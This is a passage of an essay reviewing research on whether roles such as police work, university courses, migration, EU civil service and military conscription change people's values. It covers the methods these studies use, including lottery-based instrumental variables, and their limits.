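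With only 39 people, though, the study could easily have missed a small change in values. Bardi and colleagues calculated that a sample of at least 34 would usually detect a change of half a standard deviation, which would be a large change in a value over nine months. The standard deviation measures how widely people are spread around their average, and a rise of half of one would take a typical person past about 69% of the group's original scores.

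We can use the published averages, spreads and correlations to work out more exactly which true changes in each value are compatible with the data. The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence intervals for the trainees and for the students in the second study.

| Group and value | Expected if the role shapes values | Average change (SD) | Range that fits the data (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
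| Police trainees: conformity | Up | −0.23 | −0.51 to +0.05 |
| Police trainees: power | Up | 0.00 | −0.32 to +0.32 |
| Police trainees: self-direction | Down | +0.14 | −0.10 to +0.38 |
| Psychology students: benevolence | Up | +0.01 | −0.17 to +0.20 |
| Psychology students: universalism | Up | −0.10 | −0.26 to +0.07 |
| Psychology students: power | Down | +0.12 | −0.05 to +0.29 |
| Business students: benevolence | Down | −0.16 | −0.40 to +0.08 |
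| Business students: universalism | Down | +0.19 | −0.05 to +0.43 |
| Business students: power | Up | +0.04 | −0.19 to +0.26 |

The police study is therefore fairly good evidence that the trainees did not come to value conformity much more in their first nine months. It is much weaker evidence about power, because the value they placed on it could have risen by almost a third of an SD. The power score was also unreliable. Ratings of wealth did not correlate with ratings of social power, so the researchers dropped wealth, leaving only two items.

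The trainees might also have changed before the first questionnaire, for example while they prepared their applications or in the week they took the oath. The study cannot show whether people who value conformity are more likely to apply to the police or whether the force prefers to hire them.

### Students and migrants

In their second study, Bardi and colleagues followed 131 psychology students and 65 business students at an English university, surveying them at the start of each of their three years. From the beginning, psychology students valued benevolence 0.64 SD more than business students did, universalism 0.74 SD more, and power 0.89 SD less. Choice of degree was associated with 20% of the variation in these three values.

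To check whether the first weeks of term had already changed the students, the researchers also surveyed 107 applicants who were fairly or completely sure of their choice, 8 to 11 months before the course began. Future psychologists and future business students differed by about as much as the first-years did, again with a share of .20. The courses cannot have caused these differences, because the applicants had not started them yet. However, the applicants were different people from the students in the main study, and deciding on a degree might itself have strengthened the values that fit it.

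Over the next two years, none of these three values changed significantly in either group. Psychology students came to value stimulation and hedonism more, by about 0.2 SD each. This doesn't seem to be a result of preparing for a career in therapy, and may just be how people change between 18 and 20.

The third study followed Polish migrants to Britain for a year and a half, starting within three months of their arrival. Of the 418 who joined, 151 stayed in Britain and answered all three times. They too differed from the start from people of similar age in Poland, caring more about self-direction and stimulation and less about power, security, conformity and tradition. The share of variation for the eight values on which the two countries differ most clearly was .28.

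The migrants' values did change, with self-direction rising by 0.26 SD and power by 0.33 SD. Their overall profile also moved closer to the British one, as the share of variation separating the two fell from .31 on arrival to .26 and then .16. Bardi and colleagues conclude that values change when many parts of a person's life change at once. A migrant gets a new language, new neighbours and a new health service along with the new job, whereas a police trainee usually keeps the same home and friends and can pursue at the weekend whatever the job rules out.

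This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is less clear than the summary figures suggest. British people value self-direction more than Poles do, so socialisation should have raised the migrants' score. But their score was already close to the British average when they arrived, and a year and a half later it was well above that average. Power is even harder to interpret. The average was −0.67 in Poland and −0.93 in Britain, while the migrants went from −1.39 to −1.08, which brought them closer to both averages. Perhaps people who have just moved abroad care unusually little about status, and return to normal once they have settled in.

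The three studies differ in other ways besides how much of life changed. The migrants formed a bigger sample than the trainees, and the researchers followed them for twice as long. By the last questionnaire, 40 of the remaining respondents had gone back to Poland, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. If they were the ones who disliked British ways, the study excluded its best examples of Schneider's attrition.

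### Long careers at the European Commission

Nine months, or even two years, may be too short. The political scientist Liesbet Hooghe studied senior civil servants at the European Commission, who had often worked there much longer. Their staff rules require them to act only in the interest of the European Community and take no instructions from any government. In *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* (2005), she analysed 198 questionnaires from two surveys, finished in 1997 and 2002.

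The officials were more pro-European than national elites or the public. Across thirteen policy areas, they supported decisions at European level 65% of the time, compared with 56% for national elites and 53% for the public. Hooghe also scored, from 1 to 7, their support for making European institutions, rather than member states, the main pillars of EU government. Each extra year of service was associated with a rise of only 0.014 points. At that rate, an official who arrived neutral would need 71 years to become mildly supranationalist. The estimate is imprecise, but even at the upper end of its margin of error, the change would take about 24 years.

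For the 78 officials who joined before age 30, the figure was 0.077 a year, so the same change would take 13 years. Hooghe expected the new institution to shape young recruits more easily because they have less earlier experience to weaken its influence. Most police recruits are young too, so this result may be more relevant to them than the overall average. However, the 13-year estimate has a wide margin of error, from about 7 to 75 years.

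Coming from a federal country was the best predictor of an official's score. Someone who grew up in Germany or Belgium, where power is already divided between levels of government, tended to be more supranationalist than someone from France or Britain. But people can bring fitting values to a role without choosing it because of them. Only about a quarter of officials cited the ideal of European integration as a reason for joining, while 39% mentioned building a career.

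Officials' views on issues that affected their own prospects followed a different pattern. In the earlier survey, career interests explained their views on keeping appointments free of national influence better than past experience did. National quotas for top posts help some officials and block others. Such an opinion may be a derived preference and could change with the next reform of the promotion rules.

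Hooghe studied length of service by comparing officials who had served for different periods, not by following each official over time. More than half of the people Hooghe interviewed in 1996 had left by September 2001. If disappointed officials leave early, the veterans will look more committed even if none of them changed. Murdoch, Kassim and colleagues (2019), in *Do international institutions matter?*, argue more generally that cross-sectional data cannot deal with selection. Connolly (2015), in *Values, Beliefs and Origins*, used a newer survey of the Commission to challenge the view that working there has little effect on officials' values. Hooghe's result is a reason to doubt strong socialisation in Brussels, but it does not rule it out.

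### Whether economics courses make students selfish

The longest-running version of this dispute concerns economics students. Researchers have reported since the 1960s that they behave more selfishly than others. They may have learned to do so from textbooks, which usually assume that people maximise their own payoff, or selfish people may be more likely to choose economics.

There is good evidence that some of the difference in values between people in different roles exists before they take on those roles. Adam Grant, an organisational psychologist, cites a study of more than 28,000 students in Switzerland who could donate to a fund for needy students. Among economics students, 62% donated at least once, compared with 69% of students in other subjects. Economics students were already less likely to donate before their first lecture (71% compared with 75%). Frey and Meier (2003) used records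 of students' actual donations to compare each student's giving over time. They concluded that business students were more selfish because more selfish people chose the subject, and that students of political economy were no more selfish than average. Economics students did become a little less generous during their studies, but medical and veterinary students became even less generous.

*Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?* (Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler, 2025) reports effects of both selection and training. The data come from a 2010 experiment in Berlin with 114 business students and 104 social work students, some in their first week and others in their final term. In the simplest game, a student received €10 and could give any part of it to an anonymous stranger. First-term business students were about twice as likely as first-term social work students to give nothing, and final-term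 business students about three times as likely. First-term and final-term social work students hardly differed, perhaps because social work students start out giving close to half and have little room to become more generous.

In another game, a first player received €15 and passed some of it to the student, who decided how much to pass on to a third player. When the first player passed on only €5, first-term business students still behaved much like social work students, but final-term business students kept more for themselves. They may have learned to treat a stingy first move as permission to keep more. That would change what they think the situation allows, but they might be as generous as ever with their friends.

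Petersen and colleagues also gave the students Schwartz's survey, and found that broad values differed between the two fields but not between beginners and finalists within a field. They suggest that economics training affects behaviour in a narrow range of situations but not a person's broader values. This fits the distinction between values and narrower preferences, but each group had only about fifty students, so the study could have missed a modest difference in values. The beginners and finalists were also different people, so students dropping out could explain part of the gap in behaviour.

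Two recent studies were better designed to isolate the effect of the courses, and neither found that economics made students more selfish. Petersen and colleagues describe work by Chen and others (2021) that used cut-off scores for admission to Chinese colleges. Students just above and just below a cut-off are very similar, but only some get into economics. The two groups later behaved alike in games of trust and sharing. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, measured students before and after four different intermediate microeconomics courses and compared the changes between groups, which removes differences that existed at the start. They found no discernible effect on self-interest, whatever the course taught. However, a single intermediate course involves much less exposure to economics than a degree, and the students may have absorbed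 the main ideas in an earlier course.

Courses may affect beliefs more than values. In *Economics students*, Espín and colleagues surveyed more than 500 students. Those in economics reported being more self-interested from the first year, and the gap was similar among senior students. But only the senior economics students were more likely than others to think that higher unemployment benefits would make people unwilling to work. Goossens and Méon asked first-year and final-year students whether voluntary exchange benefits both sides. Economics students agreed more than others from the start, and the gap was wider among final-year students. But Girardi and colleagues found no change in what students believed about other people's selfishness.

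If the studies that did find changes in belief are right, an economics graduate could vote differently than they would have at eighteen while caring about the same things. A student who wants the poor to be better off may start to oppose benefits after coming to believe that benefits keep people out of work. That would be a change in a derived preference, like Malik's switch to arrests when his instructors convinced him that warnings fail.

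### How much adults change on average

Reviews of longitudinal research suggest the stable averages of the English trainees are fairly typical. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* (2019) covers 25 samples of adults who answered Schwartz's questions at least twice. People mostly kept their places relative to one another, even through potentially life-changing events. Average changes were small and rarely went in the direction theory predicted.

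A newer review, *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026), combined 35 studies and found larger average effects for education, a category that includes police training. They range from 0.23 to 0.32 SD, depending on the group of values. But the averages are positive for all four parts of Schwartz's circle, including opposites such as conservation and openness to change. People can't easily come to rank both of these higher relative to their other values, so the numbers probably measure how far values moved, regardless of direction.

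Average effects that ignore the direction of change overstate how much roles and courses change people, because chance moves every average a little and these movements add up instead of cancelling out. With 39 people and no true change, we would expect an average shift of about 0.1 SD in one direction or the other. Pop and David also found that the passing of time alone had effects of 0.28 to 0.46 SD, which is as large as the effect of education or larger. Results varied so much across the studies they combined that they warn against relying on a single overall figure.

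Research on personality traits has much larger samples. Unlike values, traits such as conscientiousness describe how people usually think, feel and behave. Bardi and colleagues suspect that traits change more readily than values. *Life events and personality change* (2024), a meta-analysis of 44 studies with 121,187 participants, found that life events had small effects on traits, with larger and more consistent effects for events in work than in love. Graduation and a first job were among the events with the strongest effects.

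*Life events and personality trait change* (Haehner, Krämer and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the raw data from seven long-running surveys, covering 196,256 people. It compared each person with themselves at other times, so lasting differences between people who do and don't take a job could not distort the result. People were 0.05 SD more conscientious one year after starting a new job, and 0.04 SD more conscientious after two years. The average of all the statistically significant trait changes was also 0.05 SD, and most of these changes had practically disappeared after more than two years. By comparison, people's life satisfaction was 0.47 SD lower in the year after they lost a spouse.

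A rise of 0.05 SD moves a typical person from the middle of the group to a position above about 52% of it, a change no colleague would notice. If becoming a police officer changed values by only that much, a study would need about 2,500 recruits to detect it reliably. The police study had 39, so even its fairly strong result for conformity doesn't quite exclude a change of this size.

### What a flat average can hide

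A small average change can occur even when some people change a lot. A rise of 0.05 SD could come from one person in ten rising by half an SD while the other nine stay the same, or from large changes in opposite directions that nearly cancel out. Haehner and colleagues think life events probably affect some people strongly and others hardly at all. Their category of new jobs also combines police officers, accountants and florists, whose work might change their values in quite different directions.

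Opposite changes may have cancelled out among the English trainees. Their average for security values barely changed, but the correlation between their first and second scores was only .12, compared with .53 to .82 for the other nine values. Judging from the published figures, roughly four in ten trainees came to value security less and six in ten more, many of them by more than half a point. Bardi and colleagues suggest that police work affects this value in two opposite ways, since officers protect other people's safety and risk their own. After a fight outside a pub, one trainee might care more about safety, while another might find that danger bothers them less than they expected.

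Some of that movement is surely noise, and security stands out partly because its correlation is the lowest of ten. But over two years, the values of people in no particular transition usually correlate at about .60, and if that were the true figure here, a sample of 39 would rarely produce security's .12 by chance. A third questionnaire would have helped, because a trainee whose values had changed should stay near the second score, while one who had filled in the second form on a bad day should move back toward the first.

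The students' career plans also suggest that values moved in opposite directions. Psychology students who were considering a career in management by their third year valued power more than they had in their first, and those considering a high-paying career valued benevolence less. Bardi and colleagues tested many combinations of careers and values, so a few of these links may be due to chance. They also admit that they can't tell whether valuing power more led students to consider management or considering management led them to value power more.

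Even a large study that followed police recruits for ten years would have trouble showing whether the job changed their values, because the recruits would still have chosen to join. Someone who applies at 25 may already be growing stricter, and might have continued to do so in a job at an insurance company. Comparing recruits with people who never applied would not solve this problem, since those people may have stayed away because they were not growing stricter.

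## People placed in a role by lottery

A lottery can put people into a role whether or not they were already becoming someone who would choose it. Argentina picked its conscripts this way for most of the twentieth century. Each year the national lottery assigned a number from 1 to 1,000 to every possible three-digit ending of a man's identity number. Men whose lottery numbers were above an announced cut-off had to serve, usually for a year. The last three digits of a man's identity number were unrelated to his values before the draw. So if men who drew a call-up number differ on average from other men decades later, either the draw caused the difference or it arose by chance.

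### From the draw to the effect of serving

Some men with a call-up number did not serve because they failed the medical examination or received an exemption, and some men without one volunteered. Ronconi and Ramos-Toro (2023), in *Nation-Building Through Military Service*, found that about 51% of men with a call-up number served, compared with 12% of men without one.

Comparing everyone who served with everyone who didn't would bring selection back in, since the volunteers chose to be there. Researchers instead compare all the men who drew a call-up number with all the men who did not, including those in the first group who never wore a uniform. This gives the effect of the draw. They then work out the effect of serving as follows:

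effect of serving = (average score with a call-up number − average score without) / (share who served with a call-up number − share who served without)

Among 100 Argentine men with a call-up number, 12 would have served anyway, 39 serve only because of their number, and 49 do not serve despite the call. Another 100 men without a call-up number include about the same mix, but the 39 do not serve. If the first group scores 0.09 standard deviations (SD) higher on national pride, and the number made no difference to the other 61 men, the whole gap must come from the 39. Serving therefore raised their pride by 0.09 / 0.39 = 0.23 SD.

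Economists call this method instrumental variables, and the lottery number is the instrument. The method assumes that the draw is random, that no man would serve if not called but avoid service if called, and that the number affects a man's views only by making him serve. The last assumption is the most likely to fail, and dividing by the share of men who serve because of their number magnifies any resulting error. If that share is 17 in 100, and a bad number by itself shifts the views of everyone who draws it by 0.05 SD, the estimated effect of military service will be off by 0.29 SD.

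The answer also applies only to men like the 39, who would rather have stayed at home. Police recruits are more like the volunteers, and a volunteer may adopt a role's values more readily than a conscript, or may already hold more of them.

### Pride in the country

Ronconi and Ramos-Toro surveyed 3,086 men in 2022, between 28 and 57 years after the men's cohorts were called up, and combined two questions about national pride and attachment into an index. They found that serving raised the index by 0.23 SD, but the estimate is imprecise, and anything from about 0.02 to 0.44 SD fits the data. Serving made men 12 percentage points more likely to agree that Argentina is the best country to have been born in, whatever its problems.

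Military service had almost no effect (0.02 standard deviations) on an index of civic values, which covered voting, tax evasion and whether people may punish criminals themselves. Conscripts saluted the flag every day and swore allegiance to it, but when Ronconi and Ramos-Toro asked what lessons the army taught, hardly anyone mentioned civic duties. The men seem to have kept the specific lessons the army taught them without becoming better citizens in general.

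Jakobsen and Serritzlew (2026), in *Does universal conscription impose a civic penalty?*, interviewed 1,101 Danish men by telephone, 15 years after they took part in the conscription lottery of early 2000. A call-up number had no significant effect on the men's national attachment, trust or willingness to contribute to society. However, if serving had as large an effect as in Argentina, the gap between men with and without a call-up number would have been only about 0.10 SD, and the study was designed to detect gaps of at least 0.15 SD. The study is therefore good evidence against a large effect on patriotism, but weaker evidence against a modest one.

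### Obedience and the use of force

An earlier Argentine study, *The Long-Term Effect of Military Conscription on Personality and Beliefs* (2020), found broader changes. Ertola Navajas, López Villalba and colleagues surveyed 1,133 men in 2018, 24 to 42 years after call-up. Serving moved men towards what the researchers call a military mindset, by 0.34 standard deviations on an index of personality and 0.38 on an index of beliefs. About 7% of men without a call-up number accepted military coups against elected governments, and serving raised acceptance by 18 percentage points. It also raised support for the right to bear arms by 15 points and support for conscription by 17 points.

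Ertola Navajas and colleagues also describe the conscripts as more disciplined and more authoritarian, but both differences could easily be due to chance, and the one for discipline is close to zero. That is surprising, since discipline is the trait we would most expect a year of drill to teach. Only 6% of the men they emailed completed the survey. Respondents were about as likely to have a call-up number as men in general, which suggests that the lottery did not affect who answered, but they may still be unusual in other ways.

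In Denmark, service seems to have had the opposite effect on attitudes to authority. Men with a call-up number rated teaching children obedience and respect for authority 0.18 standard deviations less important than men without one did, which implies that serving lowered the rating by 0.40 standard deviations. The result narrowly misses statistical significance once Jakobsen and Serritzlew adjust for the number of outcomes they tested. They also cite research finding that conscription increased crime in Argentina and reduced it in Denmark.

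It is hard to generalise about how being a soldier changes people, because armies differ in what they teach. Ronconi and Ramos-Toro found that the effect of service on civic values was 0.46 SD higher for men who served after Argentina's return to democracy in 1983 than for men who served before. Service under a government that intervened in the economy made men more favourable to regulation, and service under a pro-market government made them less so. The estimated fall in support under the pro-market government is 84 percentage points, which is hard to believe when only 52% of the comparison group supported regulation, so it is safer to trust the direction of this effect than its size. Ertola Navajas and colleagues, with a smaller sample, found no significant difference between men who served under the dictatorship and men who served later.

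### Attitudes to other groups

Conscripts share barracks with people they might never have met otherwise. In one survey, Argentine men estimated how many of ten Argentines were like them in the most important ways. Men without a call-up number said about four, and serving raised the answer by 0.65. Serving also made men less likely to object to indigenous or gay neighbours. But Ertola Navajas and colleagues found that Argentine conscripts scored lower on a general scale of tolerance. Service may make men warmer towards their compatriots but less patient with people who disagree with them, or the two surveys may have reached different men.

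A shared national identity may also make people less welcoming to foreigners. *Serving Countries, Shaping Views* (De Luca, Montalbano and Stillman, 2025) compared men born just before and just after the cut-off when 21 European countries suspended conscription. Among men without university degrees, those who escaped conscription were 0.05 to 0.07 SD more positive about immigrants. Women born in the same years showed no such difference, so a general change between generations is unlikely to explain it. Vincenzo Bove and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that ending conscription raised men's trust in institutions by only 0.026 SD.

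During the Vietnam War, the United States drafted men by a lottery of birth dates. Green and Hyman-Metzger (2024), in *The Vietnam Draft Lottery and Whites’ Racial Attitudes*, studied 1,204 white men born from 1950 to 1952 who answered a national survey between 1978 and 2021. Across 20 questions or sets of questions about race, men with a call-up number gave answers 0.07 SD more favourable to Black people and to policies meant to help them than other men did. Only about one man in six served because of his number, so the implied effect of serving is about 0.43 SD.

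Green and Hyman-Metzger warn that this may be a chance result, because it does not survive a correction for all the outcomes they planned to examine. They also estimate that the gap was 0.18 SD in 1978, which would mean that service had moved these men by about a full standard deviation, an effect so large that it is hard to believe. Bleemer (2026), in *The Vietnam War and Racial Integration*, used the same lottery with voter records and found precisely no effect of service on white veterans' racial integration, but Black and Native American veterans became more likely to marry white spouses and to live in integrated neighbourhoods. White veterans could have changed their opinions without changing whom they married or where they lived, but Bleemer's result is a reason for caution.

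The Vietnam draft lottery also shows that comparing veterans with non-veterans can be misleading. In *Military Service and Immigrants' Integration*, Zhang and Lee (2025) studied about 28,500 immigrant men in the 2000 census, nearly thirty years after the draft. Veterans were 7.7 percentage points more likely than similar non-veterans to have become citizens. They were also more likely to speak only English at home and to have married someone born in America. But men whose lottery numbers were called were no more integrated than men whose numbers were not, and Zhang and Lee conclude that well-integrated immigrants had been more likely to join up.

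That is probably right for much of the gap, but the evidence is less decisive than it looks. Only about 7 in 100 of these men served because of their number, so the estimated effect of serving is very uncertain. For citizenship, the data fit anything from a fall of 21 points to a rise just short of the veterans' 7.7-point lead. For speaking only English at home, the range includes the veterans' lead.

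### Soldiers sent to a war and soldiers sent elsewhere

In all of these lotteries, the men who serve differ from the rest in having been soldiers, and some have also seen fighting. Researchers can separate the two in Turkey. *Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?* (Kibris and Cesur, 2022) reports that the armed forces drafted 97% of men who reached the age of induction between 1984 and 2011, most of them for 15 to 18 months. After training, a lottery among men of the same branch and military occupation decided where each would be based. About a quarter went to the south-east, where the state was fighting the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK).

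Kibris and Cesur analysed a 2019 survey of about 5,000 of these men, carried out in provinces away from the fighting. They measured each man's exposure by the number of combatants killed in his district while he was based there. Among men posted near any fighting, the most exposed third scored 0.30 SD higher on an index of animosity than men posted where there was none. The index includes opposition to peace talks, support for military solutions and reluctance to have neighbours from ethnic minorities. The most exposed men also placed themselves 0.30 SD further to the political right. Lower levels of exposure had little effect on either measure.

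Both groups were conscripts, so the soldier's role cannot explain the difference between them. The difference came from being near intense fighting, including whatever the men saw there and whatever their officers and comrades told them about it. The effect on animosity was clearest among men who had been in combat or had seen people hurt, but Kibris and Cesur could not rule out that life on a base in a war zone also contributed. They could not measure the effect of military service without a war, because hardly any Turkish men had avoided serving.

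In Argentina, conscripts who served in peacetime became more attached to their country, by 0.31 SD, while those called up in years of conflict did not. Few of the men called up in those years fought, and only 5.8% of conscripts went to the Falklands/Malvinas war. So ordinary service can strengthen attachment to a country, and intense fighting can produce hostility to an enemy and to people who resemble that enemy. If police work is similar, two recruits from the same academy could come to see the public differently because one went to a quiet town and the other to a violent district.

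### What the draft number did by itself

A draft lottery number can change a man's politics before he serves. When the United States held its first Vietnam draft lottery in December 1969, a low number meant an early call-up, and many students were about to lose their deferments. Green and Hyman-Metzger describe a study by Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker of 260 people first interviewed as high-school students in 1965. By 1973, the men whose numbers put them at high risk of being drafted had more liberal views and preferred more liberal candidates. Whether they had served did not explain the shift.

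The obvious explanation is that these men now had a strong reason to oppose the war. A young man who had always wanted to stay alive learned that the government might send him to Vietnam, so he came to prefer politicians who would end the fighting. That would be a change in a derived preference. The same motive would also explain why the effect had faded by 1982, when the draft no longer threatened anyone.

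This finding violates the third assumption of the instrumental-variable method. A researcher who divided the shift in these men's politics by the share who served would attribute to service an effect of the threat of having to serve. The same problem may affect the Danish results. Men with a call-up number were 0.17 SD more interested in politics 15 years later, and Jakobsen and Serritzlew suggest that being conscripted may have drawn their attention to the political system that required it. Their estimate that serving raises political interest by 0.38 SD holds only if receiving the number had no effect of its own.

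Researchers can check whether the draw itself changed attitudes by looking at men whose numbers had little or no effect on whether they served. In the 1972 American lottery, the government assigned numbers but never called anyone up. Green and Hyman-Metzger found no difference in racial attitudes between white men with high and low numbers in that lottery, or among men born from 1944 to 1949, whose numbers hardly affected whether they served. So if the shift in racial attitudes is real, it probably came from service. Ertola Navajas and colleagues did a similar check on Argentines born in 1976, who drew numbers shortly before conscription ended, and found no differences. But that check covered a single birth year, and the other years in their survey supplied only 37 to 81 men each.

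### Values, attitudes and beliefs

Most of these outcomes are too specific to count as values. Someone's view of coups or of one ethnic group is an attitude toward a particular thing, and their estimate of how many Argentines resemble them is a belief. The table classifies the main results.

| Study | Years from call-up to survey | Outcome | Effect of serving | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
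| Ronconi and Ramos-Toro | 28–57 | National pride and attachment | +0.23 SD | Attitude |
| Ronconi and Ramos-Toro | 28–57 | Altruism | −0.01 SD, not significant | Value |
| Ertola Navajas and colleagues | 24–42 | Acceptance of coups | +18 points | Attitude |
| Jakobsen and Serritzlew | 15 | Importance of obedience in children | −0.40 SD | Close to a value |
| Green and Hyman-Metzger | 6–51 | White men's views about race | +0.43 SD | Attitudes and beliefs |
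| Zhang and Lee | 28–30 | Becoming a citizen | −7 points, not significant | Behaviour |
| Kibris and Cesur | 8–35 | Animosity | +0.30 SD (intense conflict, not service itself) | Attitude |

None of these lottery studies used Schwartz's questionnaires. Their closest measures to his values are those of altruism and moral universalism in the Argentine survey of 2022, and service had no significant effect on either. But the true effect on altruism could be anywhere from about −0.21 to +0.19 SD, which overlaps with the range for national pride. The survey is therefore not enough to conclude that service affected the two differently, or that it changes attitudes but not values.

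Of the four tests for a changed value, these studies are best suited to testing whether a change lasts after a person leaves the role. Many of the men had been civilians for decades and no longer had a superior to please. In Turkey, the effects of intense conflict were about as large among men discharged at least 20 years earlier as in the whole sample. The effect on white Americans' views about race seems to have been less durable. If it declined at the steady rate that Green and Hyman-Metzger estimate, it would have disappeared by about 2010.

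Some of these lasting effects may come from lasting beliefs. A Turkish veteran whose friends died in an ambush may oppose peace talks at 50 because he is convinced the other side would break any agreement. Nobody tested what these men would want if they believed otherwise. White soldiers who served alongside Black soldiers may have stopped believing a stereotype. Men with a call-up number rated Black people's intelligence and work ethic about 0.2 SD more favourably relative to white people's, and that alone could have changed which policies they thought fair.

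If a role changes a person's general concerns, the change should also appear in other parts of life. Argentine veterans' attachment to their country did not extend to paying taxes or voting. White Americans' views about race shifted without any detectable change in their party, ideology or support for social welfare programmes. Both changes look more like shifts in specific attitudes than in general concerns.

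In the Turkish study, men who had been in combat were also more aggressive and agreed more strongly that the key to living well is "obedience, discipline, and compliance with ethical behavior". That statement is close to what Schwartz calls conformity, and it has nothing to do with the PKK. The Danish result also extends beyond military life, since it concerns how to bring up children. These two results are the best candidates for a changed value, though the effects are in opposite directions.

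### Lives that service changed

Military service interrupts a young man's studies or job and may affect whom he meets, whom he marries and what work he does afterwards. Any of these could change his outlook by the age of 60. The lottery would still be the original cause, but the change would have come from his life after the army rather than his time as a soldier.

Ronconi and Ramos-Toro looked for such differences and found little effect on men's education, work, marriages or religion. Their estimates for college degrees and marriage could each be off by about 10 percentage points, so moderate effects remain possible. Service did change men's friendships. Among men whose parents had not finished high school, those who served were 17 points more likely to confide in a college graduate. Men who served were also 17 points more likely to say they still talked, at least occasionally, about the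 lessons of military service. Their national pride may therefore have lasted partly because they kept talking about their service, and it might have faded in a man who lost touch with his old comrades.

In Turkey, exposure to conflict had no sizeable effect on unemployment, family income or symptoms of depression, and controlling for them did not change the main results. In the United States, it is more plausible that a changed life course explains some of the effects of service. Veterans could get help with the cost of college, and Zhang and Lee found that service made immigrants 12 percentage points more likely to graduate. Bleemer thinks better economic standing may explain part of the integration of Black and Native American veterans.

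Ang and Chinoy (2025), in *Vanguard*, studied Black Americans drafted in the First World War and found that service increased their civic activism. The increase came from the soldiers who had faced the worst discrimination in the army, and migration and improved socioeconomic status explained little of it. These men had not adopted the standards of the officers who mistreated them. They may have come to care more about equality, or they may have cared about it all along and learned that serving their country would not be enough to get it.

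## Acting the part and attending to different reasons

An Argentine conscript saluted the flag on his first morning in the army because soldiers were expected to. Military service could not yet have changed what he valued. People can behave as a role requires for years without changing their values. A role can also affect choices through salience, the degree to which a consideration is active in a person's mind when they choose. The person then acts on their own concerns, but the role influences which ones.

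### Three reasons to cooperate

Diplomats in international organisations often have to work with rules their own governments dislike. In *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, Checkel (2005) considered three mechanisms that might lead these diplomats to take on new roles or interests: strategic calculation, role playing and normative suasion.

Suppose a diplomat called Ilves joins a Council of Europe committee that wants minorities to be able to school their children in their own languages. At first she opposes the idea, as her government does. A year later she is helping the committee write the rules.

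She may be calculating that a reputation for blocking minority rights would hurt her country's chances of joining the European Union. In that case, she would go back to blocking the rules if the EU stopped admitting new members. Schimmelfennig (2005), in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization*, argues that Central and Eastern European countries that had violated liberal norms complied with them over the long run only when EU or NATO membership depended on it.

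Or perhaps Ilves is role playing. The committee has made her its chair, and chairs look for wording that everyone can accept, so she does too, without working out each time what her country gains. She still thinks all children should learn in the national language, and says so to her husband at dinner. When her term ends, she starts objecting again.

In normative suasion, she changes her mind. A colleague from a bilingual region argues with her for months and convinces her that children have a right to lessons in the language they speak at home. She begins to push for schools that offer these lessons within her own ministry, even though this doesn't help her career.

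Checkel (2013), in *Socialization and Organized Political Violence*, distinguishes two types of socialisation. In Type I, people learn a role and behave as the group expects, whether or not they like the role or agree with it. In Type II, they accept the group's norms as right, and may also adopt its interests or identity. Ilves shows Type I socialisation if she cooperates only as chair, and Type II if her colleague has convinced her. Calculation alone produces neither type, because Checkel describes each of them as replacing it. (The psychologist Herbert Kelman had already drawn a similar distinction between three processes of social influence.)

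| Why Ilves cooperates | If the reward disappears | If she stops being chair |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic calculation | She stops | She continues while the reward lasts |
| Role playing | She continues | She stops |
| Normative suasion | She continues | She continues |

The middle row shows why it isn't enough to test whether a change survives the end of rewards and supervision. Ilves would pass that test as chair, because she isn't acting for a reward, but her view of minority schools hasn't changed. Someone would have to ask her at home or wait until her term ends to find that out.

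Role playing is easy to explain with fixed values. Ilves has always wanted to do her job properly, and she believes that a chair's job is to find agreement. Her preference for compromise comes from that wish and that belief, so it ends when she is no longer chair.

Normative suasion is harder to classify because the classification depends on what her colleague said. If he convinced her that minorities with their own schools are less likely to want independence, she may care about national unity as much as before and have changed only her belief about how to protect it. She would now accept the committee's norm as right, which is what Type II requires, but her preference would still be derived from her concern for unity. So even Type II socialisation does not show that someone's fundamental preferences have changed.

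In Checkel's account, Type II ends with people taking the norms for granted. He suggests that they might then give interviewers unreflective answers, such as that this is just how things are done. But such answers are weak evidence that someone thinks a norm is right. A clerk may file every form in triplicate for thirty years without wondering whether it is a good idea. Ilves, whose colleague had to argue with her for months, could explain why she supports minority schools.

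According to Checkel, persuasion seems to need settings insulated from politics, and discussion works better than lecturing. People with few existing views on the subject are also easier to socialise. An earlier study, *Why Comply?* (Checkel 2001), compared how Germany and Ukraine responded to Council of Europe norms on citizenship and minorities. Cost-benefit calculation explained the response better in Germany, while persuasion and learning explained it better in Ukraine, where many of the officials were political novices. But Ukraine also had more centralised institutions, so the comparison can't show that inexperience made the difference.

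Type II socialisation may be rare among officials. Checkel (2004), in *Social Mechanisms and the Quality of Cooperation*, found little evidence that officials and policymakers were "going native" in EU institutions. This agrees with Hooghe's finding that long service at the European Commission made little difference to officials' views.

### Medical students who put their ideals aside

In 1955 the sociologist Howard Becker began following students around the University of Kansas Medical School. He and his colleagues Blanche Geer, Everett Hughes and Anselm Strauss published the results in 1961 as *Boys in White*. Most of the students had arrived wanting to help people and to learn everything a doctor might need. They soon found there was far too much to learn, so they began to study what they thought the faculty would test.

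Bloom explains in *The Sociology of Medical Education*, a 1965 review of the field, that the students also learned to "play it cool". They were cooperative in front of the faculty but more independent and critical among themselves. Becker and his colleagues did not think the students were coming to see themselves as doctors. The school kept refusing them responsibility for patients, which reminded them that they were still students.

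In 1964 Becker called the general process "situational adjustment". Someone who enters a new situation learns what it takes to stay there and do well. If they want that enough and can do it, they become the kind of person the situation requires. When the situation changes, they adjust again. Becker warned that observers often mistake this for a change in personality.

If that is right, the students' idealism should have returned once examinations no longer mattered, and Becker and Geer concluded that it did. They thought the students had set their ideals aside while those ideals were of no use in getting through school, rather than lost them. As graduation approached, students again talked about helping patients, with a better idea of what a doctor can do. The pressure from examinations had probably begun to ease before then. In *Stress Beneath White Coats*, a review of the book, Saslow notes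 that grades and examinations were somewhat less important in the clinical years, although students still had too much to learn.

*How I Learned What a Crock Was* (Becker, 1993) gives an example of how students can seem callous while keeping their original ideals. On a ward round, a student dismissed a talkative patient as a "crock". After a week of questions, Becker and the students worked out that the word meant a patient with many complaints but no physical disease that anyone could find. A man with an ulcer was not a crock, even though his doctor considered ulcers psychosomatic, because the ulcer was real.

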